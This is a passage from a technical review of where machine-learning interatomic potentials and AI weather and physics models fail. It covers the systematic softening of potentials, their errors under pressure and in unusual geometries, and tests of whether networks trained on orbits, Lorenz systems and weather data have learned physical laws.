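A set of atoms has an energy for every possible arrangement, and together these energies form its potential energy surface. If only two coordinates could vary, the surface would look like a landscape in which height stands for energy. A stable crystal sits at the bottom of a valley, and when an atom hops from one site to another, the crystal crosses a pass. The force on an atom is the downhill slope, so it is zero at the bottom of the valley and large on a steep wall.

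Close to the floor, moving an atom by a small distance x raises the energy by about

ΔE = ½kx²,

where k is the curvature of the valley. The force pulling the atom back is kx, and an atom of mass m vibrates at a frequency of √(k/m)/2π. A shallow valley therefore means weak forces and slow vibrations.

Most of the early training data came from calculations called relaxations. A program starts from a guessed crystal structure, calculates the forces by density-functional theory (DFT) and moves the atoms to lower the energy until the forces almost vanish. Each step yields a structure with a known energy and known forces. The MPtrj dataset, which was used to train many potentials, contains 1.58 million such structures from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. Because the starting guesses are usually good, most of these structures lie near an energy minimum, and high-energy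 structures and the transition states between minima hardly appear.

### Softening

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three potentials trained on Materials Project relaxations: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. All three tended to underestimate how steeply energy rises as atoms move away from a stable structure, so the predicted forces and energy differences were too small. The researchers call this softening and attribute it to the training data. Nearly all the forces in that data were small, so the networks had few examples of large ones to learn from.

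Suppose a potential makes every energy difference 20 per cent too small. The curvature k is then also 20 per cent too small, and because the frequency depends on its square root, vibrations slow down by about 11 per cent (√0.8 ≈ 0.894). A barrier of 0.5 electronvolts (eV) becomes 0.4 eV. Atoms cross a barrier of height B at a rate roughly proportional to

exp(−B/k_BT),

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, k_BT is 0.02585 eV, so atoms jump exp(0.1/0.02585) ≈ 48 times as often as they should. (The slower vibrations also give them fewer attempts, which would reduce the factor to about 43.) At 1,000 K the same error speeds up the jumps only about threefold. A modest error in energy can thus make a poor battery material look like a good conductor at room temperature.

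Deng and colleagues looked for softening in several kinds of structure that relaxations of bulk crystals rarely visit.

| Test | Cases | Result compared with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Energy needed to create a surface | 147 surfaces of 29 elements and compounds | Too low, with a few exceptions |
| Energy of missing, extra or swapped atoms | About 130 defects in 32 chemical systems | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | Too low in more than 90% |
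| Barriers to moving magnesium ions | 470 paths through 110 structures | Mostly too low; average error 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 for CHGNet, 0.49 for M3GNet |
| Forces in hot structures | 1,000 compounds sampled at 1,000 K | Too small in more than 90% |

An error of 0.30 eV in a barrier changes the predicted jump rate at room temperature by a factor of about 100,000, so even the best of the three potentials would be of little use for estimating how fast magnesium moves through a new material.

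For the hot structures, the researchers plotted predicted forces against DFT forces and used the slope of the best-fitting line as a "softening scale". A slope of 1 means no softening. CHGNet had a slope of 0.86 on a lithium borophosphate. A slope below 1 can appear even when the model has no correctable bias, as with weather forecasts judged only on extreme days.

A further experiment shows that the bias was real. Deng and colleagues multiplied CHGNet's forces by a single constant fitted to one hot structure. On 100 other structures of the same compound, the average error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström. If the forces had only looked too small because of the way the plot was drawn, scaling them up should have made the predictions worse. But the correction removed only an eighth of the error, and across the 1,000 compounds a perfect rescaling would remove about 15 per cent, so most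 of the potentials' error did not come from uniformly underestimating forces.

The training data only partly explain the softening. MACE-MP-0, which has 11 times as many parameters as CHGNet, softened less even though both were trained on the same 1.58 million structures.

Some later potentials overestimate stiffness instead of underestimating it. Gao and Wang (2025), in *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Elastic Property Prediction*, calculated the stiffness of nearly 11,000 materials. CHGNet's shear modulus, which measures resistance to a change of shape, was typically 48 per cent too low. MatterSim's was typically only 2 per cent too low, while MACE's was 14 per cent too high and SevenNet's 10 per cent too high. CHGNet's typical error for resistance to uniform compression was under 3 per cent. Softening is common in one generation of potentials, and it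 affects some deformations far more than others.

### Squeezing crystals to 150 gigapascals

Pressure pushes all the atoms in a crystal closer together at once, which raises the crystal's energy. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used DFT to relax about 190,000 materials at seven pressures between 0 and 150 gigapascals (GPa), then used eight potentials to relax a held-out share of them. The table gives the average energy error for five of the eight, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. The last two rows show results for versions that the researchers trained further on high-pressure structures.

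| Potential | 0 GPa | 50 GPa | 100 GPa | 150 GPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 33.8 | 116.6 | 253.9 | 346.8 |
| GRACE-2L-OAM | 5.8 | 23.6 | 51.6 | 163.3 |
| Orb-v3 | 4.7 | 26.2 | 58.8 | 113.8 |
| MatterSim-v1 | 11.1 | 40.7 | 60.7 | 76.6 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 4.1 | 16.5 | 29.2 | 41.7 |
| MatterSim, fine-tuned | 73.5 | 21.0 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| eSEN, fine-tuned | 24.6 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 32.4 |

Every original potential got worse as the pressure rose, but by very different amounts. Loew and colleagues blame the training data rather than network design. The data clearly matter, since M3GNet, the worst of the eight, was trained only on Materials Project structures. But GRACE and eSEN were trained on the same data as each other, and GRACE's error at 150 GPa was four times eSEN's. eSEN was the only potential also trained to restore structures whose atoms had been deliberately displaced, which may have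 helped.

Under pressure, M3GNet made crystals too stiff, predicting volumes that were too large, while Orb-v3 made them too soft. Orb-v3's developers had removed randomly displaced and rescaled structures from the training data because these caused unphysical behaviour in pairs of atoms. Loew and colleagues suspect that this improved the model near equilibrium but harmed it under pressure.

At high pressure, too, the range of each variable looks familiar. In the DFT data, the distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour runs from 0.74 to nearly 5 ångströms at ambient pressure, and from 0.72 to about 3.3 ångströms at 150 GPa. Nearly every distance in the compressed crystals therefore falls within the ambient range. Compression changes which elements are that close together and how many neighbours are that close at once.

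Further training on compressed structures restored most of the accuracy lost at the highest pressures, but it raised MatterSim's error at ambient pressure from 11 to 74 meV per atom as the network lost some of what it had learned before. The fine-tuned eSEN gave better energies than the original only at 100 GPa and above. Loew and colleagues expect that mixing some of the original data into the fine-tuning would reduce the loss of earlier learning.

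Training a potential on compressed structures along with others does not seem to make it less accurate at ambient pressure. De Breuck and colleagues trained two versions of their potential Tuga-FF, one with high-pressure, low-dimensional and molecular structures and one without. At ambient pressure, both had an average error of 13.6 meV per atom.

Their tests of five other published potentials also show that compression can make a potential fail in two ways. At 150 GPa, TensorNet and QET got the volume wrong by 31 and 25 per cent, because they made the repulsion between atoms too weak and the crystals collapsed. MACE-MATPES-0 got the volume right to within 4 per cent but gave the resulting structure an energy about 1.7 eV per atom too low. Four of the five were trained on identical data, so the differences among those four come from the networks. Accuracy at ambient pressure was a poor guide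 to accuracy at 150 GPa, where TensorNet went from the best of the four to the worst.

At every pressure tested, all five potentials also had larger volume errors than they would have had by returning the starting structure unchanged. The volume of that structure was already within about 2 per cent of the correct value.

### Simulations of measured minerals

All these tests treat DFT results as the truth. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) instead compared six potentials with laboratory measurements on about 1,500 minerals. It simulated each mineral for 50 picoseconds, or 50,000 steps, at its measured temperature and pressure. A run counted as a failure if it broke down before the end or if a predicted property was wrong by more than 100 per cent.

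CHGNet and M3GNet failed in more than 85 per cent of the runs. Orb and MatterSim completed all of them. MACE and SevenNet completed about 95 per cent of the runs at extreme temperatures and pressures, but only about 75 per cent of those on minerals in which different elements share the same sites at random. Errors in energy and force early in a run were a poor predictor of a later breakdown.

These failures have little to do with extreme conditions. Only 75 of the minerals were in the high-temperature and high-pressure group, and the two older potentials failed about as often on ordinary minerals at room temperature. The cause seems to be how the potentials behave when atoms are very close together. Mannan and colleagues moved pairs of identical atoms together and compared the force curves with a Morse potential, a standard smooth formula for a bond. In the region where atoms repel each other,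 the curves from CHGNet and M3GNet bent 100 to 1,000 times as sharply. A tiny movement can therefore expose an atom to a sudden, very large force, and the simulation breaks down unless its time steps are impractically short. The energy surface can be too gentle on average and still be very rough where atoms nearly touch, a region that relaxations almost never reach.

Part of the 85 per cent may come from the simulation setup. UniFFBench let each crystal's volume change, which gives a faulty potential another way to fail. Deng and colleagues held the volume fixed when they ran CHGNet at 1,000 K on 1,000 compounds to collect their hot structures.

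A simulation can run to completion and still be inaccurate. The four more stable potentials had average density errors of up to about 10 per cent, while practical uses require 2 to 3 per cent. UMA and MACE-OMAT, two potentials trained on far more data, completed every run but had density errors of 5.3 and 6.9 per cent. Orb never crashed, but its predicted stiffness differed from the measured value by more than 80 per cent. The version tested predicts forces directly instead of calculating them as the slope of an energy, so its forces may not be consistent with any single energy surface. This may help explain the error, because stiffness depends on how forces change as the crystal deforms.

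Some of these errors come from DFT itself. Mannan and colleagues compared calculated densities with measured ones for ten minerals. The average error was 2.5 per cent for DFT and 5.2 per cent for the potentials. A potential that reproduced DFT perfectly would therefore only just meet the practical standard, and the potentials tested had about twice that error.

The training data are also inconsistent, a problem separate from unfamiliar structures. For certain metals, the Materials Project adds an energy correction only when oxygen or fluorine is present. The data therefore describe two incompatible energy surfaces, and a network that learns both produces a transition between them that is not in the data. According to Mannan and colleagues, this causes false repulsion when oxygen or fluorine approaches such a metal and helps explain large errors even for some common pairs of elements.

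### From a solid block to a wire of atoms

Researchers using an electron microscope have watched two joined grains of zirconia (zirconium dioxide) separate, with the neck between them thinning to a wire of single atoms. The chemistry stays the same, but the atoms lose most of their neighbours, so the process isolates the effect of unfamiliar geometry. In *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026) calculated DFT energies and forces for solid zirconia, slabs, particles, necks and wires, and tested 26 potentials on these structures without further training.

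The researchers first removed any constant energy offset for each element, since potentials trained with different DFT settings can have different energy zero points and still give the same forces. Typical errors were then around 20 meV per atom in energy and 400 meV per ångström in force. Orb-v3 did best, with errors of 6 meV per atom and 197 meV per ångström, and its largest force errors were in the necks and wires. The researchers consider even this force error too large for reliable simulations of the process. The test is also probably easier than real use, because they excluded the steepest parts of the energy surface by discarding every structure in which the force on any atom exceeded 3 eV per ångström.

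Orb-v3 performed well here but declined rapidly under pressure, although the two studies may not have used the same version of it. When Zanineli and colleagues fine-tuned a potential on one geometry, it improved on that geometry but often got worse on the others. Training on a mixture of all five reduced the errors on all of them. A lower average error did not reliably improve predictions of stiffness, vibrations or the behaviour of the stretched neck.

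### Withholding elements and structures

Researchers can also create an unfamiliar case by removing a whole category of materials from the training data, as others did with strong cyclones and protein folds. Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), using three databases with between 76,000 and a million entries. In each test, they withheld every material that contained a certain element, contained any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or had a certain crystal symmetry. Their models predict a crystal's formation energy, the energy gained or lost when it forms from its elements. The models do not predict forces, so the results apply only indirectly to interatomic potentials.

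The researchers scored the models with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project data, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the withheld elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so for 68 per cent. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 for every withheld crystal symmetry. A slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so removing all the cubic crystals still leaves many that are almost cubic.

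To see which test materials were really unfamiliar, Li and colleagues measured how densely training examples surrounded each one in the model's internal representation. When they withheld magnesium compounds from training, 76 per cent of those compounds still fell in well-covered regions. When they withheld all materials with five or more elements, 92 per cent did. By this measure, success on materials with five or more elements is mostly interpolation, meaning prediction between known examples, although GNoME's developers at Google DeepMind had presented it as an ability that emerges in large models.

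When oxygen was withheld, however, 87 per cent of the oxygen compounds lay outside the covered regions, and R² for these was close to zero. Predictions were also poor for hydrogen and fluorine. To find out why, the researchers trained a second model to correct the first one's errors. It relied mainly on chemical features and much less on the arrangement of the atoms. These failures fit the definition of a novel regime, because the relation between composition and energy is different for these elements.

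A model with a low R² can still be useful. If the true energies are −3, −2 and −1 and the model predicts −2, −1 and 0, then R² is −0.5, although the order is perfect. Much of ALIGNN's failure on oxygen compounds was a shift of this kind, since its predictions were too high overall but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. For hydrogen compounds, the correlation was 0.7. A few reference calculations might be enough to remove the shift.

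In *Learning Between the Lines*, Soyemi, Barros and colleagues (2026) built a small potential for 12 metals from about 10,000 structures. A version trained only on pure metals and two-metal alloys predicted the energies of four-metal alloys with an average error of 60 meV per atom. A version also trained on three-metal alloys had the same average error, but the first version made more large errors, mostly on alloys containing vanadium.

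The researchers then added pure gold to the training data and tested the potential on gold alloys, which the training data did not include. The predicted energies were 160 meV per atom too high on average but followed the DFT values closely, with an R² of 0.993 for the fit. The researchers conclude that the potential ranks gold alloys correctly. That may be too generous, because the test included each alloy at a wide range of volumes. Strongly compressed alloys have much higher energies than relaxed ones, and a potential can reproduce that trend without correctly predicting which of two relaxed alloys is more stable. An average error of 210 meV per atom is large for comparing relaxed alloys.

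### When more data makes things worse

More training data steadily improved Li and colleagues' models on familiar cases, but it helped little or did harm on truly unfamiliar ones. When fluorine was withheld from training, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made ALIGNN's predictions for fluorine compounds worse. When hydrogen was withheld from the largest database, going from about 10,000 to a million materials increased the error on hydrogen compounds fivefold. Longer training had a similar effect. Predictions for fluorine compounds improved for the first 20 rounds and then got worse, while those for familiar materials kept improving.

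The model's errors on hydrogen compounds were scattered around zero after training on 1 per cent of the data, but shifted upwards and spread out after training on all of it. The model had learned the rules for compounds without hydrogen more precisely, and it applied them more strongly to hydrogen compounds, where they do not hold.

These results concern adding more data of the same kind while the relevant element is still missing. Large datasets may still help in practice, because current potentials train on nearly every element. Their data tend to lack familiar elements in unusual arrangements, which researchers can calculate.

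### Distorted and hot structures

Several newer datasets deliberately include such arrangements. OMat24 has about 101 million structures, most of them away from equilibrium. MatterSim's training data has 17 million structures, covering temperatures up to 5,000 K and pressures up to 1,000 GPa.

Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT*, tested 24 potentials on about 54,000 structures, including grain boundaries, dislocations and alloys of up to ten metals. Many of these structures differ greatly from perfect crystals. For grain boundaries in transition metals, CHGNet's errors were typically 10 to 37 meV per atom in energy and 100 to 455 meV per ångström in force. EquiformerV2 models trained on OMat24 had errors of at most about 5 meV per atom and 70 meV per ångström on most of the datasets. On defects, they were more accurate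 than potentials that specialists had built for particular metals.

These results weaken the case that potentials generally fail on defects, but they do not extend to every unusual arrangement. Atoms at a grain boundary inside a metal still have neighbours on all sides, unlike atoms at a free surface. For tungsten clusters with free surfaces, the lowest energy error of any potential was 19 meV per atom, and the lowest force error was 190 meV per ångström, about the same as Orb-v3's force error on zirconia. The smaller version of MatterSim had an energy error of 869 meV per atom on these clusters. Its training at enormous pressures covered crowded atoms, which helps little in predicting the energy of atoms that have lost half their neighbours.

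### Repairs that inherit the fault

Most users who need high accuracy fine-tune a potential on their own material. The correction that needs the least data is a single constant, which Deng and colleagues fitted to one structure of lithium borophosphate. When they instead adjusted all of CHGNet's parameters using ten structures, its force error fell from 0.190 to 0.125 eV per ångström. The training and test structures came from one simulation of one compound, so this is evidence that a small dataset can fix a potential for a particular material, but it doesn't show that the potential is fixed in general. The preprint's abstract says that a single data point can effectively correct softening. *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, the published version, says only in its abstract that much of the error is systematic and can be corrected efficiently.

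Deng and colleagues took their fine-tuning structures from a simulation driven by DFT. Such simulations take a lot of computation, so many users run the simulation with the potential itself and use DFT only to recalculate a selection of the resulting structures. The energies and forces are then correct, but the potential still determines which structures are sampled. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (Wong and Yang, 2026) tests whether this matters, using a liquid mixture of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. The starting potential, MACE-MP-0b, had been trained only on solid crystals.

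In the first method, the researchers ran five separate simulations with MACE-MP-0b and fine-tuned it on up to 50 structures from them. In the second, they ran one simulation, fine-tuned the model on about ten structures, and used the improved potential to run the next stage, repeating this until they had 50 structures. Both methods used the same total simulation time.

On 22 independent structures, the original potential had an energy error of 21.2 meV per atom. The first method reduced this to about 10 and the second to 5.8. With the first method, adding structures beyond the first ten brought almost no improvement. With the second, the error dropped from 10.1 to 6.0 as soon as the training data included structures from an already corrected potential. The force errors of the two final potentials were almost identical, so checking only the forces would have missed the difference in energy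 error. In longer simulations, potentials from the first method produced chemical reactions that do not occur.

A likely explanation is that a faulty potential leads the simulation to the wrong arrangements of atoms. With the corrected potential, the simulation reaches arrangements it never reached before, for which the potential has no data. The study tested one liquid, with one sequence of runs per method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The results still suggest fine-tuning in several rounds, which requires no more DFT calculations than a single round.

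### The leading potentials of late 2026

Developers mostly compare potentials on Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard. A potential has to decide which of about 250,000 hypothetical crystals are stable, and its main score is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of crystals it calls stable that really are, and R is the share of stable crystals that it finds. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *ILMlip*, report that the best F1 score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years. The leader in November 2026, DPA-4.1-MAX-OAM-PFT, scores 0.935.

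F1 depends on energies near the valley floor, where training data have always been plentiful. A second score on the leaderboard is more informative about softening. It measures the error in predicting how well a crystal conducts heat, which depends on the curvature of the valley and on how its walls depart from a parabola. *DPA4* (2026) describes this score as sensitive to how smooth the learned surface is and to whether the forces are consistent with an energy. A perfect potential scores 0, and one that scores 2 gets no credit. MACE-MPA-0, which is widely used for simulations, scores 0.41. The current leader scores 0.08, and *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gives leading values of about 0.06 to 0.13.

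Better network design accounts for part of this progress. *EquiformerV3* (2026) compares two generations of one network, both trained only on MPtrj, the dataset of crystal relaxations. On heat conduction, where lower scores are better, the older generation scores 1.676 and the newer one 0.275. Relaxation data therefore contain more information about the energy surface away from its minima than the early potentials captured.

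A high F1 score for predicting crystal stability does not guarantee an accurate potential energy surface. A version of Tuga-FF scores 0.910 on F1 but only 0.38 on heat conduction. F1 also depends on which known crystals the new ones are compared with. When De Breuck and colleagues replaced the usual reference set with a larger one, the share of test crystals that counted as stable fell from 21.5 to 12.5 per cent, and every potential's F1 score fell.

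The leaderboard tests only bulk inorganic crystals, not surfaces, wires or liquids, and its rankings are a poor guide to performance at high pressure. Hänseroth and Dreßler ran broader tests on their own fast potentials, the best of which reaches an F1 score of 0.91. One of them predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 K, and 119 of 120 simulations in a heating test ran to the end. These results contrast sharply with the breakdowns of CHGNet and M3GNet. Disordered solids were harder, with force errors of 19 to 31 per cent of the typical spread in forces. Predicted densities for molten alkali chlorides were 11 to 18 per cent too low, partly because the DFT method used to generate the training data also underestimates them.

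Early versions of these potentials also had false energy minima at very short distances, where two atoms could stick together. Hänseroth and Dreßler fixed this with a known formula for the repulsion between atomic nuclei, which takes over from the network when atoms come too close. They also limited how strongly the network can respond to very crowded atoms. On ordinary test structures, potentials with both safeguards were 0.1 per cent less accurate in energy and 0.6 per cent less accurate in force than those with neither, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to add them.

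## Have the models learned physical laws or patterns in their data?

The models have learned a mixture of physical laws and patterns in their data. AI weather models respond realistically to some disturbances unlike anything in their training data, which suggests that they have learned much about how the atmosphere works. AlphaFold seems to have learned roughly which arrangements of a protein have low energy. In both cases, the learned physics is approximate and works best in conditions close to those in the training data. A failure on an unfamiliar case shows that a model's rules differ from physical law somewhere, but it is weak evidence that the model has only memorised patterns.

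### The argument from failure

Researchers often treat failed predictions as evidence about learning. Sun and colleagues, for example, call extrapolation a key aspect of learning, and they designed their cyclone experiment to find out whether FourCastNet had learned weather dynamics well enough to extrapolate. The argument runs:

1. A model that had learned the law would predict every case the law covers.
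2. This model fails on some of those cases.
3. So this model has not learned the law.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise is well supported for cyclones stronger than any in training and for drug molecules in altered binding sites. The evidence is weaker for record temperatures, where the measured size of the failure depends on the reference data and on how researchers choose the days.

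The first premise is false as it stands. HRES solves the equations of motion, yet it too forecast the 2021 heatwave in western North America poorly more than a week ahead. Its starting data are imperfect and its grid is coarse, and an AI model has the same limitations.

Errors in the starting data can make forecasts much worse. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, a 2025 study of GraphCast, searched for the changes to the starting data that most improved the model's forecasts. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in such data, and they were physically consistent across temperature, humidity and vertical motion. But the search used the weather that followed, so some of the changes may have compensated for faults in GraphCast itself.

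Training a model to minimize squared error can also make it violate a physical law that it has learned perfectly. Suppose a network has learned a planet's exact circular orbit but cannot determine which of two opposite points the planet will reach. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is halfway between them, inside the star. An average of outcomes that each obey a physical law often violates that law, which may explain part of the mismatch between wind and pressure in FourCastNet's cyclones.

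Averaging does not explain every violation. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, at a speed proportional to the pressure slope, a relation called geostrophic balance. Because the relation is proportional, an average of balanced states is also balanced. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) measured how much further forecasts depart from this balance than ERA5 does, in metres per second, where zero is ideal.

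| Lead time | HRES | NeuralGCM | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.29 | −0.32 | −0.25 | 0.95 | 4.90 |
| 5 days | 0.10 | −0.52 | 0.40 | 1.74 | 16.65 |
| 10 days | 0.17 | −0.50 | 2.08 | 1.76 | 28.79 |

Most of the AI models keep the balance approximately, but FuXi loses it. FuXi's pressure field may still be fairly accurate, because the balance depends on the slopes of the field, which small errors can change substantially. In the middle latitudes, a one-metre difference in the height of a pressure surface between grid points 28 km apart corresponds to a wind of about 3.5 metres per second. Errors that small in the height hardly affect ordinary scores.

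Small errors can also add up in one direction. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on paths through a maze. It learned to solve the maze, but its paths were longer than those in the training data. Slight detours nearly always lengthen a path, so they do not cancel out. A network can therefore learn a motion well and still get a physical quantity, such as distance or energy, systematically wrong.

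Success does not prove that a model has learned the law either. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) examined eight climate emulators whose only inputs were sea temperatures and sea ice. Most of them reproduced the observed cooling of the stratosphere, although none of their inputs could have caused it. One reproduced a regular cycle in stratospheric winds, but only during the years it had trained on.

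### A network trained on planetary orbits

Tests of what a network has learned are easier to interpret when the data follow a simple, known law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones. On new solar systems, the network's squared error in predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

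They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system. The predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The correct answer was

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For five samples of the network's predictions, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple control method the true positions, velocities and masses, the search found Newton's law every time.

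Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because all the samples came from one network and one test set. A formula search on inaccurate predictions partly fits noise, which differs from sample to sample. The formulas do confirm that the force predictions were inaccurate.

A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so even a network that had learned the motion perfectly could not calculate the size of the force from positions alone. To reduce this problem, the researchers included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. In the test on our solar system, they also scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. The predictions were still poor, so missing masses cannot fully explain the errors.

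Experiments with networks trained on the board game Othello suggest another reason. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions contained errors but often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks had learned just enough about the board to predict moves. Similarly, a network can predict orbits without representing force in a form it can reuse.

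### Kepler's law or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and the follow-up found that it had done so only roughly. The best linear formula for recovering a position from its code had an R² of 0.86, which is too inaccurate for a law that depends on distance.

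Liu and colleagues then trained networks on plain coordinates for one planet orbiting a star of fixed mass. During training, they added noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors instead of letting them build up. They also varied how many past positions the networks received. The table shows how accurately (R²) a linear formula could recover two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activity.

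| Past positions received | Force on the planet | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two positions has to compute how the planet's velocity is changing, which amounts to calculating the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Networks given 100 positions made better long-range forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

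Both kinds of network learned something true about orbits. Kepler's ellipses are exact for one planet and one star, but they fail if a second star comes close, while Newton's law still holds. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based networks could handle a truly new situation, but they did not test this. Their method can show that the information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it.

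*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a similar result for another network trained on simulated orbits. The network's internal frequencies scaled as orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. Any network that predicts orbits accurately has to get their periods right, so this is little evidence that this one learned the force.

### Half of a chaotic system

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a much simplified model of convection, now called Lorenz-63:

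dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Plotted in three dimensions, its path looks like a butterfly. It circles one wing, then the other, switching at irregular intervals. The same equations apply in both wings, and anyone who assumed equations of this form could work out all the coefficients from one wing alone.

Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, tested whether neural networks trained on one wing of the Lorenz system could forecast the other. Their main network had two layers of 128 neurons and predicted the system's state one small time step ahead. Its errors were typically below 0.03 in scaled units when it trained on both wings. When it trained on only one, its errors in the other wing were about 0.7, and its forecasts went straight back to the wing it had trained on. FourCastNet's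 forecasts of unfamiliar cyclones similarly moved back towards familiar pressures.

Leaving out only the tip of a wing did less damage. Errors there were roughly ten times larger than elsewhere, but the forecasts were still reasonable, and long simulations did enter the missing region.

The term xy helps explain why a whole wing is so hard to predict. Near x = y = 8, the best straight-line approximation to xy is 8x + 8y − 64, which gives the correct value of 64 at that point. In the other wing, at x = y = −8, the true value is again 64 but the approximation gives −192, so a pattern that fits one region well can have the wrong sign in another.

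Scher and Messori also found signs that a network trained on both wings had learned separate rules for each. They identified 20 neurons in each layer whose output hardly changed in the left wing, and froze them at their average values. Forecasts in the left wing stayed almost as good, while errors in part of the right wing rose sharply. Nearly all of the 20 network designs they tried behaved this way.

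The result may depend on the type of neuron. Scher and Messori used neurons that build a function out of straight-line pieces. *Neural Networks as Geometric Chaotic Maps* (2019) found that small networks of such neurons, trained on small datasets, could not reproduce Lorenz-63, whereas a network of four neurons with smooth curves learned it from 40 data points. Those points came from both wings of the butterfly, however, so the test doesn't show whether the smooth network could have predicted a wing missing from its training data.

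The result was the opposite in a second system, Lorenz-95, which has 40 variables arranged in a circle, like weather stations along a line of latitude. When Scher and Messori left some of its states out of training, their network predicted those states as accurately as the others. The network applied the same rule at every point on the circle, using only nearby values, so a new overall state probably consisted mostly of local patterns that were in the training data.

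Scher and Messori warn against applying the butterfly result directly to climate. They say removing a wing is more like having a model simulate winter without any winter data than like leaving out a few rare extremes.

### Disturbing an AI atmosphere

The strongest evidence that weather models have learned some dynamics comes from adding artificial disturbances to the atmospheres they simulate. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started Pangu-Weather from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day. At each step, they subtracted the change the model predicted for that average state, so the atmosphere stayed unchanged unless they disturbed it.

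In the hardest test, they lowered a pressure surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific but left the wind and temperature unchanged, a combination that rarely occurs in real weather. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low pressure at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires. After six hours, it was blowing almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, close to geostrophic balance.

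The other tests also gave realistic results. Weak, steady heating in the tropics set off waves that spread into the middle latitudes over 20 days. A disturbance over the North Pacific grew into storms with fronts. Weak low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic became hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hectopascals below normal. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, a disturbance that had intensified in moist air died away.

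In Hakim and Masanam's tests of Pangu-Weather, the effects of each disturbance spread outwards at plausible speeds. They had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents this. But the researchers judged the results mostly by whether they looked right, and did not run the same tests on a physics-based model.

*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) compared how a physics-based model and two AI models, GraphCast and SFNO, responded to the same disturbance. All three produced similar horizontal patterns. In the physics-based model, the disturbance also sent out a gravity wave, a fast ripple like one on a pond. This wave was weak in SFNO and absent in GraphCast, and both AI models made the disturbance too strong and too deep.

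Other studies find that AI models handle small, fast disturbances badly. Pangu-Weather strongly damps small random disturbances in its first step, according to *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025). *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer models. Errors spread to larger scales as they should, but very small errors grew too slowly at first, and some models did not transfer energy between scales realistically. Training does little to teach models such details, because they barely affect the average error and often die out or become unpredictable within one six-hour step.

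Models also differ in how well they have learned the links between variables. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four models perfect values of one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. In the two general-purpose models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, the correction also improved other variables, even in the tropics. GraphCast performed worst and became unstable in one test.

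### An approximate energy function in AlphaFold

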